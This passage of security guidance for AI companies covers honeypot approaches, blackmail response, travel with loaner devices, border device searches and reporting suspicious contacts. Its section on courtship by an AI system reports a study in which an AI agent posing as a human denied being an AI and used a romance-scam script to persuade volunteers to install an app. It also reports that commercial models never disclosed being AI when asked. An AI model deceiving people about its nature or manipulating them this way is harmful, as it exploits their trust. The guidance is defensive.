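Restricting what staff discuss is fairer than restricting whom they talk to. Dana can discuss anything on her public list with anyone, but she can't discuss the length of a training run even with her former supervisor. The rule does prevent her from asking an outside expert for help with an unpublished problem. The company can ease this restriction by clearing more material before each conference, such as old failed experiments that no longer give a rival much advantage. It should also have a fast way to approve sharing safety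 findings, so that a researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw in other labs' models can warn them.

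## Preparing staff for romantic and sexual approaches

News reports use the word "honeypot" for several kinds of approach, which need different defences. A stranger at a reception has one evening to get information from a researcher, while someone she is dating may have months and may spend time alone with her phone.

| Kind of approach | What the attacker wants | Best public evidence | What helps most |
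|---|---|---|---|
| Brief seduction | A few minutes with a phone or laptop, or a talkative target | Officials' accounts | Keeping work devices locked and out of reach |
| Long relationship | Information over many years | Convictions | Limits on what any partner may learn |
| Blackmail with intimate material | Obedience | Convictions | An employer the victim isn't afraid to call |
| Online courtship by someone never met | Information, money or an installed program | A guilty plea | Sending nothing sensitive to someone she has never met |

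### Cases that reached court

David Slater, a retired US Army officer who worked for the Air Force as a civilian, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to disclose national defence information. He had sent classified details about Russia's war in Ukraine to someone on a dating site who claimed to be a Ukrainian woman.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, sent men to court women in West Germany. *How Do Spy Honeytraps Work, and How Do You Prove One?* (Sunny, 2026) discusses these "Romeo" agents alongside Soviet blackmail. One of their targets, Gabriele Gast, was researching her doctorate when she met a Stasi officer in 1968. She later became an analyst in West Germany's foreign intelligence service and passed on its secrets until 1990. A court convicted her the following year.

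The best-known blackmail case is that of John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow. In the 1950s Soviet agents photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain, and used the photographs to make him spy for them for about seven years. The blackmail worked largely because he could not tell his employer about the photographs.

Some famous cases are less certain. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) describes Katrina Leung as a double agent who had affairs with two FBI agents while passing secrets to China. But a judge dismissed the case against her in 2005 because of prosecutors' misconduct, and she later pleaded guilty only to a tax offence and to lying to the FBI.

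Slater, Gast and Vassall all worked for governments, and no public court case appears to involve a romantic approach to an employee of an AI developer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, but published accounts of his case mention no seduction.

### What people in the industry report

Some experts have described the threat under their own names. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, told Dorfman and Cadell that the US constantly has to remove people from its missions in China because of honeypots. He would have had good reason to know, but unlike diplomats in Beijing, most engineers in San Francisco don't live under surveillance by Chinese intelligence.

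James Mulvenon works for Pamir Consulting, which sells risk assessments to companies that invest in China. In October 2025 he told The Times of London that he was getting many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. According to Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*, he also said that two women who knew a lot about a conference on investment risk had tried to enter it, but security turned them away. Neither account describes a seduction, and ordinary scammers also use photographs of attractive people.

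The same newspaper quoted an unnamed former intelligence officer about a Russian woman who married an American aerospace engineer and spied on his industry. The officer called such marriages very common, but nobody can check that claim without names, dates or a count.

The most relevant account comes from an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. Prokerala reports that a woman approached him at a gym in New York in 2026. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up in California, then suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and told Google's security team. He later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, but the evidence behind Google's conclusion is not public. Trainers can still use the story, because it shows an employee reporting a suspicious contact without having to prove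 anything.

A member of Google's security team also estimated that suspected honeypot incidents had nearly doubled in a year, but the report gives no numbers. If the total rose from six to 11, chance could easily explain the increase. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, 11 or more of the 17 incidents would fall in the second year about one time in six. Google also advised staff about such approaches during 2026, so people may have reported incidents they would previously have ignored.

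The true number could also be higher than reported. LaRae Quy, a former FBI agent, told Dorfman and Cadell about a Silicon Valley firm that refused to help prosecute a suspected Chinese spy in the late 1980s because it feared bad publicity. A company would presumably be even less willing to publicise a case involving an employee's sex life.

### The allegations about Nvidia

In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio indicated that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. The FBI assessed that US intelligence did not show that she was an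 officer or asset of a Chinese service. On 5 December CIA director John Ratcliffe broadly confirmed her ties to Chinese intelligence, according to Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026).

Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and does not think he gave her confidential information. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and Reuters could not reach Alice Huang. Officials have not publicly shown that Chinese intelligence directed the relationship or that she passed on any secrets. Contact with the ministry does not prove either, since Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with it.

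Companies can learn from the case even if she was never a spy. According to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026), Jensen Huang told senators that he had not reported the relationship to the government because his lawyers had advised that he didn't have to. Ratcliffe thinks he should have disclosed it. An AI company can prevent this kind of dispute by requiring everyone, including the chief executive, to tell a designated lawyer about an intimate relationship with anyone at a customer, supplier or competitor. The rule addresses ordinary conflicts of interest, so it applies whatever the partner's sex or nationality.

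### Courtship by an AI system

An online courtship used to take a person weeks of work. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system could do that work. For a week, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each.

Each volunteer chatted with two partners and thought both were people. One was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made small typing mistakes, waited before replying and denied being an AI. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed a seven-day plan based on romance scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and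 the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive".

The study is good evidence that an AI can pass as an attentive friend for a week, but weaker evidence that AI outperforms people at this. If the two were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap in compliance this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, which may also have affected compliance. The human partners were beginners, unlike professional scammers. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, while a real target can stop replying at any time.

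Asking the other person whether they are an AI is not a useful check. Gressel and colleagues asked three commercial models five versions of the question, 20 times each, and no model ever disclosed that it was an AI. Newer models may be more likely to disclose this, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

A short video call is also weak evidence that the person is real. The researchers also interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations about AI and found that brief "verification" calls with a swapped face were routine. Meeting in a public place at least confirms that the person exists. Until then, an employee should not send intimate pictures or money, install anything the person recommends, or discuss non-public details of her work.

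### What to teach

OpenAI's briefings use historical cases, according to The Korea Daily's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In one, Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried female and male agents in turn to see which would work. The example is useful because it shows that spies don't assume they know whom a target finds attractive. But it is so theatrical that staff may expect to recognise a honeypot at once. A briefing should also include an ordinary approach, such as the one at the gym.

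Employees can learn to notice a few things that matter more in a relationship than in a single conversation:

- The person shares an unlikely connection with the employee's past that nobody can confirm.
- Questions about her work keep returning after she changes the subject.
- The person wants to use her laptop, borrow her badge or visit the office.
- The person objects when she mentions the relationship to friends.
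- A "friend" of the person appears and offers to pay for her expertise.

Plenty of honest partners do one of these things. They are reasons to talk to someone, not grounds for accusing anybody.

Staff find it easier to follow limits that apply to every partner than to judge one person's motives, and they can do so without suspecting anyone. No partner, whether of two weeks or 20 years, should use a work device, know a work password or learn unpublished technical details. An employee can tell her boyfriend that she had a terrible week, but not which training method failed, because even an honest partner might repeat it at a party.

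### Confidential help

People will not discuss their love lives with a security team they expect to gossip or punish them. The company should name two or three contacts outside the employee's chain of command, preferably both men and women. These contacts should explain at the start what they cannot keep secret, such as an immediate danger to someone or an ongoing theft of model weights.

The security contact who takes an employee's report needs to know who approached the employee, what that person asked for, what the employee shared and which devices the person could have touched. Sexual details are almost never necessary. The notes should stay out of the employee's personnel file, because someone who stole a record of employees' affairs could use it to blackmail them.

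The company should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for having a relationship that turns out to be a honeypot, for reporting it late, or for raising a false alarm. The promise should also cover an employee who gave something away under pressure and then came forward, because otherwise a blackmailer can use that first disclosure to demand more. It can't cover someone who knowingly continues to hand over secrets.

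The security team can check whether the person's stated employer or profession is real, but should not follow or investigate partners on its own. If there is good reason to suspect espionage, the police or the FBI should investigate. The contact should also tell the employee what the team concluded, as someone apparently did for the Google engineer. Otherwise she may not know whether to end the relationship.

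### When blackmail has begun

Blackmail can begin without any relationship, because an attacker can now make convincing intimate images from ordinary photographs. The employee should do the same things whether the images are real or fake:

1. She gives the blackmailer nothing, including money or a document that seems harmless. Paying shows that the threat works, and the document would give the blackmailer something else to hold over her.
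2. She keeps the messages, account names and payment details, and doesn't delete her own account. She does not need to show the images to anyone at work.
3. She calls one of the company's confidential contacts, at any hour. If she is in physical danger, she calls the police first.
4. The company helps her contact the police or, in the United States, the FBI. She then stops replying, unless investigators ask her to continue and she agrees.
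5. The security team ends her signed-in sessions and replaces any device the person could have handled. It may also pause her access to model weights, and should tell her when it will review the decision. Her pay and position should not change.
6. The company pays for a lawyer and counselling, and helps her get the images removed. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required many online platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, including AI-generated fakes.

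The blackmailer may publish the images anyway, so the company should not promise that he won't. It can promise that she will not lose her job if he does. If she believes that, the blackmailer loses much of his power over her. But she may be more afraid of what her family will think, and the contact can offer to help her decide whom to tell and how.

If an employee has already handed something over, the security team needs to know exactly what, because the team can replace a stolen password within minutes, but an unpublished method stays useful to a rival for months.

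### Advice based on sex or ethnicity

The reported idea of keeping single male employees away from conferences abroad has a serious security argument behind it. Intelligence services target people they think are vulnerable, and someone travelling alone may be lonely and have nobody nearby to ask for advice. In some countries, the local service may also be able to enter the hotel room. Keeping an employee at home prevents him from meeting a honeypot at the conference, even if he remembers little of his training.

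The known cases do not support choosing single men for this training. Gast was a woman, Vassall's blackmailers used men, and Jensen Huang is married. Married people may be easier to blackmail because they have more to hide. The Google engineer met the suspected spy at a gym in New York, not at a conference abroad.

The benefit would probably be tiny as well. Suppose a company's single men make 30 such trips a year, and one trip in 1,000 leads to a successful honeypot. Keeping them all at home would prevent one about every 33 years, if the spies did not approach a colleague instead. Those employees would miss 30 chances a year to present their work. The company would also risk lawsuits, because US federal law forbids employers to discriminate by sex, race or national origin, and California law adds marital status.

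Advice to be wary of Chinese or Russian women may also lead staff to treat colleagues' marriages to Chinese partners as security risks. Those colleagues would then have good reason not to tell the security team about a real approach. Similar suspicion appeared online after The Times published its claims, when people joked about technology executives' Asian wives, as TechSpot reported.

Better evidence could change the argument, but several companies would need to pool their records of confirmed approaches and of how many trips single men and other employees made, then compare people with similar jobs and destinations. If 2% of single men's trips and 1% of other employees' trips led to an approach, the companies would need about 2,300 trips by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reported suspicions alone would not be enough, because people who have heard that they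 are targets will report more.

Even a real difference between groups would not justify a travel ban if a less restrictive measure worked about as well. The companies would have to show that keeping one group at home reduced the total number of successful approaches, and that a briefing or a travelling companion would not have done the same. Until then, they should base extra help on what people can access and where they are going, rather than on their sex or marital status.

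## Travelling to high-risk countries with company devices

A researcher who guards her company's secrets in conversation may still be carrying many of them on her laptop. At home, locked offices, the company's network and nearby colleagues help to protect it. Abroad, she loses most of that protection at once:

- Border officials can inspect her devices and may demand that she unlock them.
- Strangers can enter her hotel room. University of Bath's *Keeping information safe when travelling on business to high-risk destinations* warns that intruders have broken into rooms to steal devices or plant keyloggers, and that even the hotel safe is not secure.
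- Someone else runs the hotel and conference networks.
- Local law may give the authorities access to data that the law at home would protect.
- Her colleagues may be asleep. At 5 pm in Hong Kong it is 1 or 2 am in San Francisco, so a second-channel check may have to wait until morning.

No published account appears to describe an AI developer losing weights or code through a traveller's device. The nearest evidence comes from other research institutions. Berkeley Lab's *Technology use during foreign travel requirements* reports that foreign governments have become more likely to track or seize the US laboratory's devices when staff take them to certain countries, but it gives no figures.

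### Border searches and compelled unlocking

US Customs and Border Protection searched devices 55,318 times in fiscal 2025, up from 33,296 in 2018, according to Mayer Brown's *Traveling Abroad?* (2026). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high* cites CBC News data showing 32% more searches in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 than in the same period a year earlier.

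The risk per crossing is still small. CBP processed more than 419 million travellers in fiscal 2025, according to Steptoe's *Navigating US border searches of electronic devices*, or about 7,600 for every device search. At that rate, a company whose staff enter the US 4,000 times a year would expect about one search every two years. The rate for an AI company could be higher, because officers disproportionately search people who aren't US citizens.

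Under CBP's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), an officer can do a basic search, which means looking through the device, without any suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents, which requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion or a national security concern. A search still counts as basic if the officer connects equipment only to get past a password. anoni.net (2026), a digital rights news digest, added up CBP's quarterly figures and found 52,081 searches in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, of which about 9% were advanced.

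Officers may not deliberately use a device to reach information stored only in the cloud, but they can read emails, chats and documents that apps have saved on the device, even in airplane mode. The rules also require officers to treat business information as confidential and to keep copies for no more than 21 days. But there are exceptions for immigration, customs and other enforcement matters, and the document gives companies no enforceable rights.

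Courts have added little protection. *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights* (Laperruque, 2026) criticises an appeals court for overturning limits that lower courts in New York had set. Appeals courts still disagree about whether a forensic search requires reasonable suspicion.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can't refuse entry to US citizens for declining to unlock a device, but it may keep the device, ordinarily for up to five days and longer with approval. Officers may turn away noncitizens who decline. Under a company rule that everyone must refuse, an American might therefore lose a laptop, and a colleague on a visa might lose her job. Both can simply unlock a device that contains nothing sensitive.

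OSAC's *Security Alert* (2026), a US consulate notice, warns that since 23 March police in Hong Kong can demand device passwords from anyone, including passengers changing planes. The maximum penalty for refusing is a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 (about US$12,800). The HKSAR Government (2026) responded that police normally need a magistrate's warrant and reasonable grounds to suspect that the device contains evidence of a national security offence, conditions the alert leaves out. Mayer Brown notes that police can search without a warrant in some circumstances. A visiting researcher is therefore unlikely to face a random demand, but if she does, encryption won't help her much because refusing to give the password can be a crime.

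### How organisations choose high-risk destinations

Even similar organisations disagree about which countries are high-risk. The University of Bath names Saudi Arabia, China and Russia. The University of Exeter's *Cybersecurity & Travel Guidance*, which credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, names Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Device security for travel and telework abroad* has no list and recommends assessing each trip. Berkeley Lab uses a US Department of Energy list and bans its devices from those countries, even on connecting flights, unless it grants an exception.

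The choice of which countries to treat as high-risk is partly political. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the European Commission was giving burner phones (cheap temporary ones) and basic laptops to some staff travelling to the United States. The Irish Times (2025), which carried the report, noted that the Commission had traditionally reserved this precaution for China. ASIS International's *Device Searches and Security at the Center of New U.S.-Bound Traveler Advice* reported that the Commission confirmed updating its US advice but said it had given no specific written instructions about burner phones. Disputes over tariffs and free speech had changed US relations with Europe that spring, but US officials had the same legal power to search phones as before.

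Chinese authorities had already given similar advice, telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). The authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the US would detain executives as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings from local officials, not a formal ban. The fear of detention had some basis, since Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at American request in 2018.

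China has since gone beyond advice. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad, and in September that the families of some AI and chip executives did too, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). Those reports rely on unnamed sources, but the rules that took effect on 15 September are public. They allow exit bans on citizens who violate technology import and export regulations, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

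The rules could also affect foreign AI companies. A Chinese citizen who works for an American lab might fly home to see her parents and find that she can't leave. None of these accounts describes such a case, but a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express warned that China can define the offences vaguely. A loaner laptop doesn't reduce this risk. The company should offer her independent legal advice and let her decide whether to visit her family.

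Commercial interests can distort a company's list too. A company that raises money in the Gulf has a reason to leave Saudi Arabia off, and one that sells to the US government has a reason to leave out the United States. It can limit this influence by rating each trip with the same questions:

1. Can officials there, or at any stop on the way, make the traveller unlock a device, and does a court have to approve?
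2. Is there evidence that the country's intelligence services seek AI secrets or tamper with visitors' devices?
3. What could someone reach with her devices and accounts?
4. Could she quickly reach a colleague, a lawyer or her consulate?

The first question will flag some friendly countries, because Britain, Australia and Singapore also have laws that can compel people to decrypt devices, as the HKSAR Government pointed out. Such a law alone need not make a trip high-risk. The third question is about access, so the traveller's nationality should not affect the rating.

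### Three levels of equipment

| | Normal laptop | Restricted laptop | Loaner with no access to weights or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Saved email, documents, code and signed-in sessions | Recent email and a few documents | Slides, travel papers and a temporary account |
| If officials copy it | They may get years of work | They get some correspondence | They get almost nothing secret |
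| If someone plants malware | It may reach everything she can | It may reach her email and contacts | It can record what she types and says on the trip |
| Extra cost per trip (assumed) | None | About $100 | About $350 |
| Effect on work | None | No coding or experiments | Little beyond the trip itself |
| Reasonable use | Low-risk trips by staff without sensitive access | Other low-risk trips | High-risk trips |

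The cost of a loaner is mostly staff time. Suppose a laptop and phone cost $2,000 together and make 15 trips a year for three years. The equipment costs about $44 per trip, while three hours of preparation and wiping at $100 an hour cost $300. If the traveller also loses half a day of work, that time costs more than the equipment and preparation combined.

The University of Helsinki's *Travel Device Service available to University staff from 10 June 2026* (2026) describes loaner devices that staff must request two weeks ahead. The laptop has only a web browser, and the phone blocks Outlook and Teams, but staff can reach most university services through a remote desktop. This keeps files off the laptop, so a thief or customs officer would find little. Malware could still capture the screen while the traveller works, so an AI company's loaner devices should have no remote access to code or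 weights either.

### Before the trip

Suppose that a conference in Hong Kong has invited Dana to speak. The trip rates as high-risk because police there can compel her to unlock her devices and her normal account can read model weights. The company should first ask whether she needs to go. She could speak by video, or a co-author without access to the weights could give the talk. Jisc's *Cyber-secure international travel* points out that the people most likely to travel are often those most likely to be targets, so refusing every such trip would keep the best-known researchers at home. If meeting people there is worth the risk, she prepares as follows:

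1. **She asks for a loaner early.** Bath wants three weeks' notice. The company should keep a few sets ready for late invitations, or people will take their normal laptops.
2. **The company suspends her access to weights and code.** It does this on her account, not just on the laptop, and ends her open sessions. This is the best-supported measure of all on technical grounds, because nobody can use her account to open something it has no permission to open.
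3. **She gets a new account for the trip.** Australia's government does this for staff visiting high-risk countries, using a pool of devices reserved for travel, according to ismcontrol.pages.dev's *ISM-1554*. A separate hardware key opens only the travel account, and her usual keys stay at home.
4. **She removes work apps from her own phone or leaves it behind.** A clean laptop achieves little if her phone still has the company chat on it.
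5. **She agrees contacts and rules.** She carries the numbers of the security team, a lawyer and her consulate on paper, in case someone takes her phone. Her team also knows that she won't request any new access until she returns. If "Dana" calls at midnight to say that she has lost her phone and needs permissions, they can refuse without having to judge her voice.

The legal team should also check whether export controls cover anything she plans to carry. Her slides and conversations should include only what the company has approved for publication.

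### During the trip

Dana turns both devices off before she reaches passport control. This makes it harder for forensic equipment to extract data from them, though it does not protect her from an order to unlock them. If an official asks to see a device, she should:

1. Explain truthfully, in a sentence or two, why she is travelling and that this is a company travel device. She should never lie, hide a device or wipe one during an inspection.
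2. Ask to call the company's lawyer if she can, but not resist. Ministry of Justice's *General advice on taking equipment abroad*, written for British officials, states that sensitive data does not justify any risk to personal safety.
3. Offer to unlock the device herself instead of giving the password, as Caltech's *Inspection of People and Baggage* suggests for US inspections.
4. Ask for a receipt if the official keeps the device, and note the time and where it happened.
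5. Stop using any device that left her sight, and call the security team from another phone.

At the hotel, Dana keeps both devices with her, including at breakfast. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mobile devices and business travellers* (2024) warns that in some countries people may search rooms and monitor hotel business centres. Such warnings presumably reflect real incidents, but agencies publish too few details for outsiders to estimate how often these happen. If Dana has to leave a laptop behind, she turns it off and checks its tamper seals when she returns. Australia's control recommends the seals, but no published test appears to show how often travellers notice a broken or replaced one.

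Some of the technical reasoning behind the usual warning about hotel Wi-Fi is out of date. Most websites and apps now encrypt their traffic, so whoever runs the network can usually see which services Dana uses but not what she writes. The greater danger is a network that shows her a fake sign-in page or a prompt to install a fake update. She should use the loaner phone's connection where possible and avoid installing anything. A company VPN hides more of her traffic, but Bath notes that some countries, such as China, regulate VPNs heavily, so the legal team should check the rules before she leaves. She should sign in only to the travel account, and only when she needs it.

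She also politely refuses USB drives, chargers and other free hardware. Bath suggests reformatting free drives or having them scanned. Older advice from CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, is not to use gifted storage at all, which is safer because a malicious USB device can pose as a keyboard and type commands even after reformatting. If the organisers need her slides, she can send them a link before the trip.

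### After the trip

Dana hands the loaner back without connecting it to the company network. On her normal computer at home, she changes any password she used on the trip. The security team deletes the travel account and ends its sessions.

The team then wipes the loaner. A virus scan alone gives little reassurance, because a capable intelligence service would test its malware against common scanners. Even wiping may leave malware in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer. The company should therefore use these devices only for travel, and retire any that an official took out of sight or that shows signs of tampering. If the team wants to investigate such a device, it should copy the contents before wiping it.

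Within two working days, someone from the security team spends 15 minutes asking Dana a few questions:

- Did any device leave her sight, even briefly?
- Did anyone ask her to unlock, repair or install something?
- Did she use an account or device that wasn't part of the plan?
- Did anyone at the hotel or border know surprisingly much about her work?
- Which restriction got in her way, and did she work around it?

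The last question may be the most useful for planning the next trip. If Dana emailed herself a document because the loaner couldn't open it, other travellers have probably done the same, and the company should fix the loaner instead of blaming her. No published study appears to have tested whether travel briefings or debriefs change travellers' behaviour, or whether travellers with loaners lose fewer secrets. The debrief takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway, and the company can ensure it happens by restoring Dana's access to the weights only afterwards.

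## Getting suspicious contacts reported

The security team can ask about suspicious contacts (approaches that may be attempts to get protected information or access) in a travel debrief. Most of these contacts happen when no debrief is scheduled, so the employee has to decide to report them.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, the strictest reporting duties apply to cleared contractors, which are companies the government has approved to handle classified information. The federal regulation *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* (eCFR, 32 CFR Part 117) sets out what they must report.

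| What the contractor learns of | Who must be told | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at one of its sites | The nearest FBI field office, with a copy to the agency that oversees the contractor's security | Promptly and in writing, even after a phone call |
| An attempt to get classified information, draw information out of a cleared employee or recruit one for a foreign service | The overseeing agency | The outsider's nationality makes no difference |
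| Adverse information about a cleared employee | The overseeing agency | Never on "rumor or innuendo" |
| Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | The overseeing agency | An immediate inquiry, and reports if it confirms the problem |

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most defence contractors. Employees normally report suspicious contacts to their company's security officer, who passes the report on. A DCSA leaflet (2021) gives examples, such as a business contact who wants information outside the scope of the contract, or a friend who asks about colleagues or job duties. Because elicitation can be subtle, DCSA tells staff to report any suspicious conversation.

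The ban on rumour covers only reports about the contractor's own employees, so staff can report a stranger who makes them vaguely uneasy but need firmer grounds to accuse a colleague. Any AI company could sensibly copy this distinction.

People who hold a security clearance also have a personal duty to report under Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3). The directive took effect on 12 June 2017 and also covers people in sensitive government positions, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence. NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, written for staff of the US nuclear regulator, explains that they must report any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, including who was involved, when it happened and what kind of contact it was. They must also report worrying behaviour by other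 clearance holders.

None of this binds an AI company that does no classified work, because Part 117 exists to protect classified information that contractors receive or produce (eCFR, 2020). If such a company later wins a classified contract and 30 of its 2,000 employees get clearances, it will have to report suspicious approaches to those 30 and attempts to get into the cleared facility. It will usually not have to report an attempt to buy an unclassified training method from one of the other 1,970.

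For those employees, the duty to report comes mostly from company policy and employment contracts. Contracts with customers may require the company to tell customers about a security incident, and laws on data breaches or stock-market disclosure may apply after a successful theft. These contracts and laws rarely cover a suspicious contact, such as a strange dinner invitation. The partnerships with AI companies that NSPM-11 called for are voluntary.

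A company policy should require employees to report only requests for protected information, offers of money for it, threats, and anything they have already given away or installed. It should let them report, without criticism, anything else that bothers them. A company can't reasonably punish an employee for missing something as vague as "suspicious behaviour", and a policy that threatens to do so will mostly produce reports that employees file to protect themselves.

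### What the government's figures measure

DCSA publishes the longest-running figures on suspicious contacts. Its 2026 report counted just over 22,000 contact reports in fiscal 2025, down from about 32,000 the year before, according to Prokerala. Over the same period, incidents in which DCSA thought a foreign entity was seeking sensitive information or technology rose from about 2,700 to 2,900. The figures cover cleared contractors and universities, so they don't measure approaches to AI companies.

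Reports fell by nearly a third while identified incidents rose by about 7%. These figures could be explained by fewer approaches, more serious ones, or less reporting by staff.

The number of contact reports depends on staff vigilance as well as on espionage. DCSA's report for fiscal 2019, *Targeting US Technologies*, describes each contact report as partly a success for the facility's awareness and reporting. The number rises when contractors train their staff better and falls when security officers start filtering out obvious spam before forwarding reports, even if spies have changed nothing. It has also changed a lot in a few years. HSToday put it at nearly 24,000 in fiscal 2021.

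The count of incidents depends on where analysts set the threshold. In August 2025, DCSA's director said the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's 32,000 reports serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). The published figure, apparently for the same reports, was about 2,700. In Air University's *Agency protects DoD classified work from adversaries*, another official spoke of 30,000 contacts a year and "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports". These differences are all larger than the increase of 200 incidents.

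Analysts also cannot identify an attempt that nobody noticed. Suppose that foreign services made 10,000 attempts a year, and that staff and analysts together caught 27% of them in the first year and 29% in the second. The count of identified attempts would rise from 2,700 to 2,900 even though the number of attempts stayed the same.

The same problem affects the breakdown by method. In the report before the latest one, résumés sent to cleared companies made up 28% of reported attempts and approaches to experts 21%, according to DCSA (2026). A résumé stays in an inbox where a security officer can examine it later, while a conversation in a bar leaves no record. An AI company can use these figures to choose training examples, but it can't infer from them that bars are safe.

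### Why employees stay silent

The easiest obstacle to remove is the effort of reporting. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, the company gave staff a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Roughly a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes and about a third within half an hour, which was fast enough to detect new campaigns. Staff kept using the button throughout the trial, and the extra work for the company was manageable. This is good evidence for email buttons, but a researcher can't use one to report a man she met at a reception. For that, she needs a number she can text or a chat channel she already has open.

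People probably fail to report suspicious contacts more often because they are unsure than because reporting takes effort. Alex Engler, who received the fake invitation to an AI policy project, and the Google engineer approached at a gym could both point only to a feeling that something was wrong. Practice seems to help, as the study at MITRE found, but it also led people to report more harmless messages. A company that wants early warnings has to accept those false alarms and tell staff that it does.

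Embarrassment and fear matter most when the employee has already made a mistake. In the university study by Hydari and colleagues, clicking on one simulated email did not put people off reporting the next, and may have made them slightly more likely to do so, by about 0.8 percentage points. This is only a little reassuring about embarrassment, because reporting a new email is much easier than admitting to having told a stranger about a failed training run.

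Fear of punishment can also distort the records. In a 1996 study of drug errors in hospitals, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership recorded more errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to speak up. If staff never admit mistakes to their security team, they may likewise be afraid to report them.

An AI company with a cleared team can't promise that team the same leniency as its other staff. Part 117 requires cleared contractors to track violations and apply a graduated scale of discipline, and the final report on a loss of classified information must name the person primarily responsible. The company should explain the difference beforehand, because an employee who reports a mistake relying on a promise that doesn't cover her will warn her colleagues not to report theirs.

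Finally, people stop reporting when nothing seems to happen. An employee who hears nothing back can't tell whether she caught a real threat, raised a false alarm or wrote to an address nobody reads. A two-line reply fixes this. Rewards could also help. Hydari and colleagues mention an experiment by Jensen and colleagues that turned reporting into a game, but note that the effects of such measures may fade. A prize for the most reports would also encourage people to send in junk.

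### The chance that somebody reports

Staff at the university reported 5.62% of the simulated phishing emails they received and clicked on 12.47%. The formula for the chance of at least one click also works for reports. If ten people act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is 1 − (1 − 0.0562)¹⁰, or about 44%. The last column of the table gives the chance of the worst outcome for the company, in which somebody clicks and nobody reports. For simplicity, it assumes that no individual both clicks and reports.

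| Recipients | At least one report | At least one click | A click but no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 16% | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 44% | 74% | 42% |
| 50 | 94% | 99.9% | 6% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |

With 200 recipients, a report is close to certain even though only 6% of people send one. Small campaigns are much more dangerous because, on these figures, the attacker has the best chance of getting a click without a report with about nine recipients. The known campaigns by SweetSpecter and TA419 were close to that size. Those groups probably kept their lists short for other reasons, but a short list also makes a report less likely.

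The result depends heavily on the report rate. At the manufacturer that Schöps and colleagues studied, 18% of recipients reported the test, and that rate would raise the chance that at least one of ten people makes a report to about 86%. A well-written invitation to a researcher might have a report rate of only 2%, which would lower that chance to 18%.

Some people are also much more likely to report than others, which the formula doesn't account for. University staff who had reported one simulated email reported the next one 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for the rest. This difference doesn't change the average result if the attacker picks people at random from the whole workforce, but spies tend to target teams. The chance that someone on a ten-person team will report is about 34% if nobody on it reported the last test, and about 61% if one person did.

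A company could therefore gain a lot from having one reliable reporter on each sensitive team. The study doesn't show that an employer can turn someone into a reliable reporter, because the 42.63% may reflect what those people were already like. But a manager can ask a team member who already reports things to be the person colleagues consult when a message seems odd. That also helps the junior researcher who has nobody to ask.

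### What happens after a report

Staff should have one reporting service to remember, with a button, a chat channel and a phone number that all lead to the same on-call team. Reports about romantic approaches can still go to the confidential contacts, who pass on only the facts needed to spot a pattern. Former employees and outside collaborators should be able to use the phone number too.

In a short report, the employee says who contacted her, when and how, what the person wanted, and what she said or did. She doesn't need to explain why it was suspicious. If she has a message, she forwards it and leaves the original where it is.

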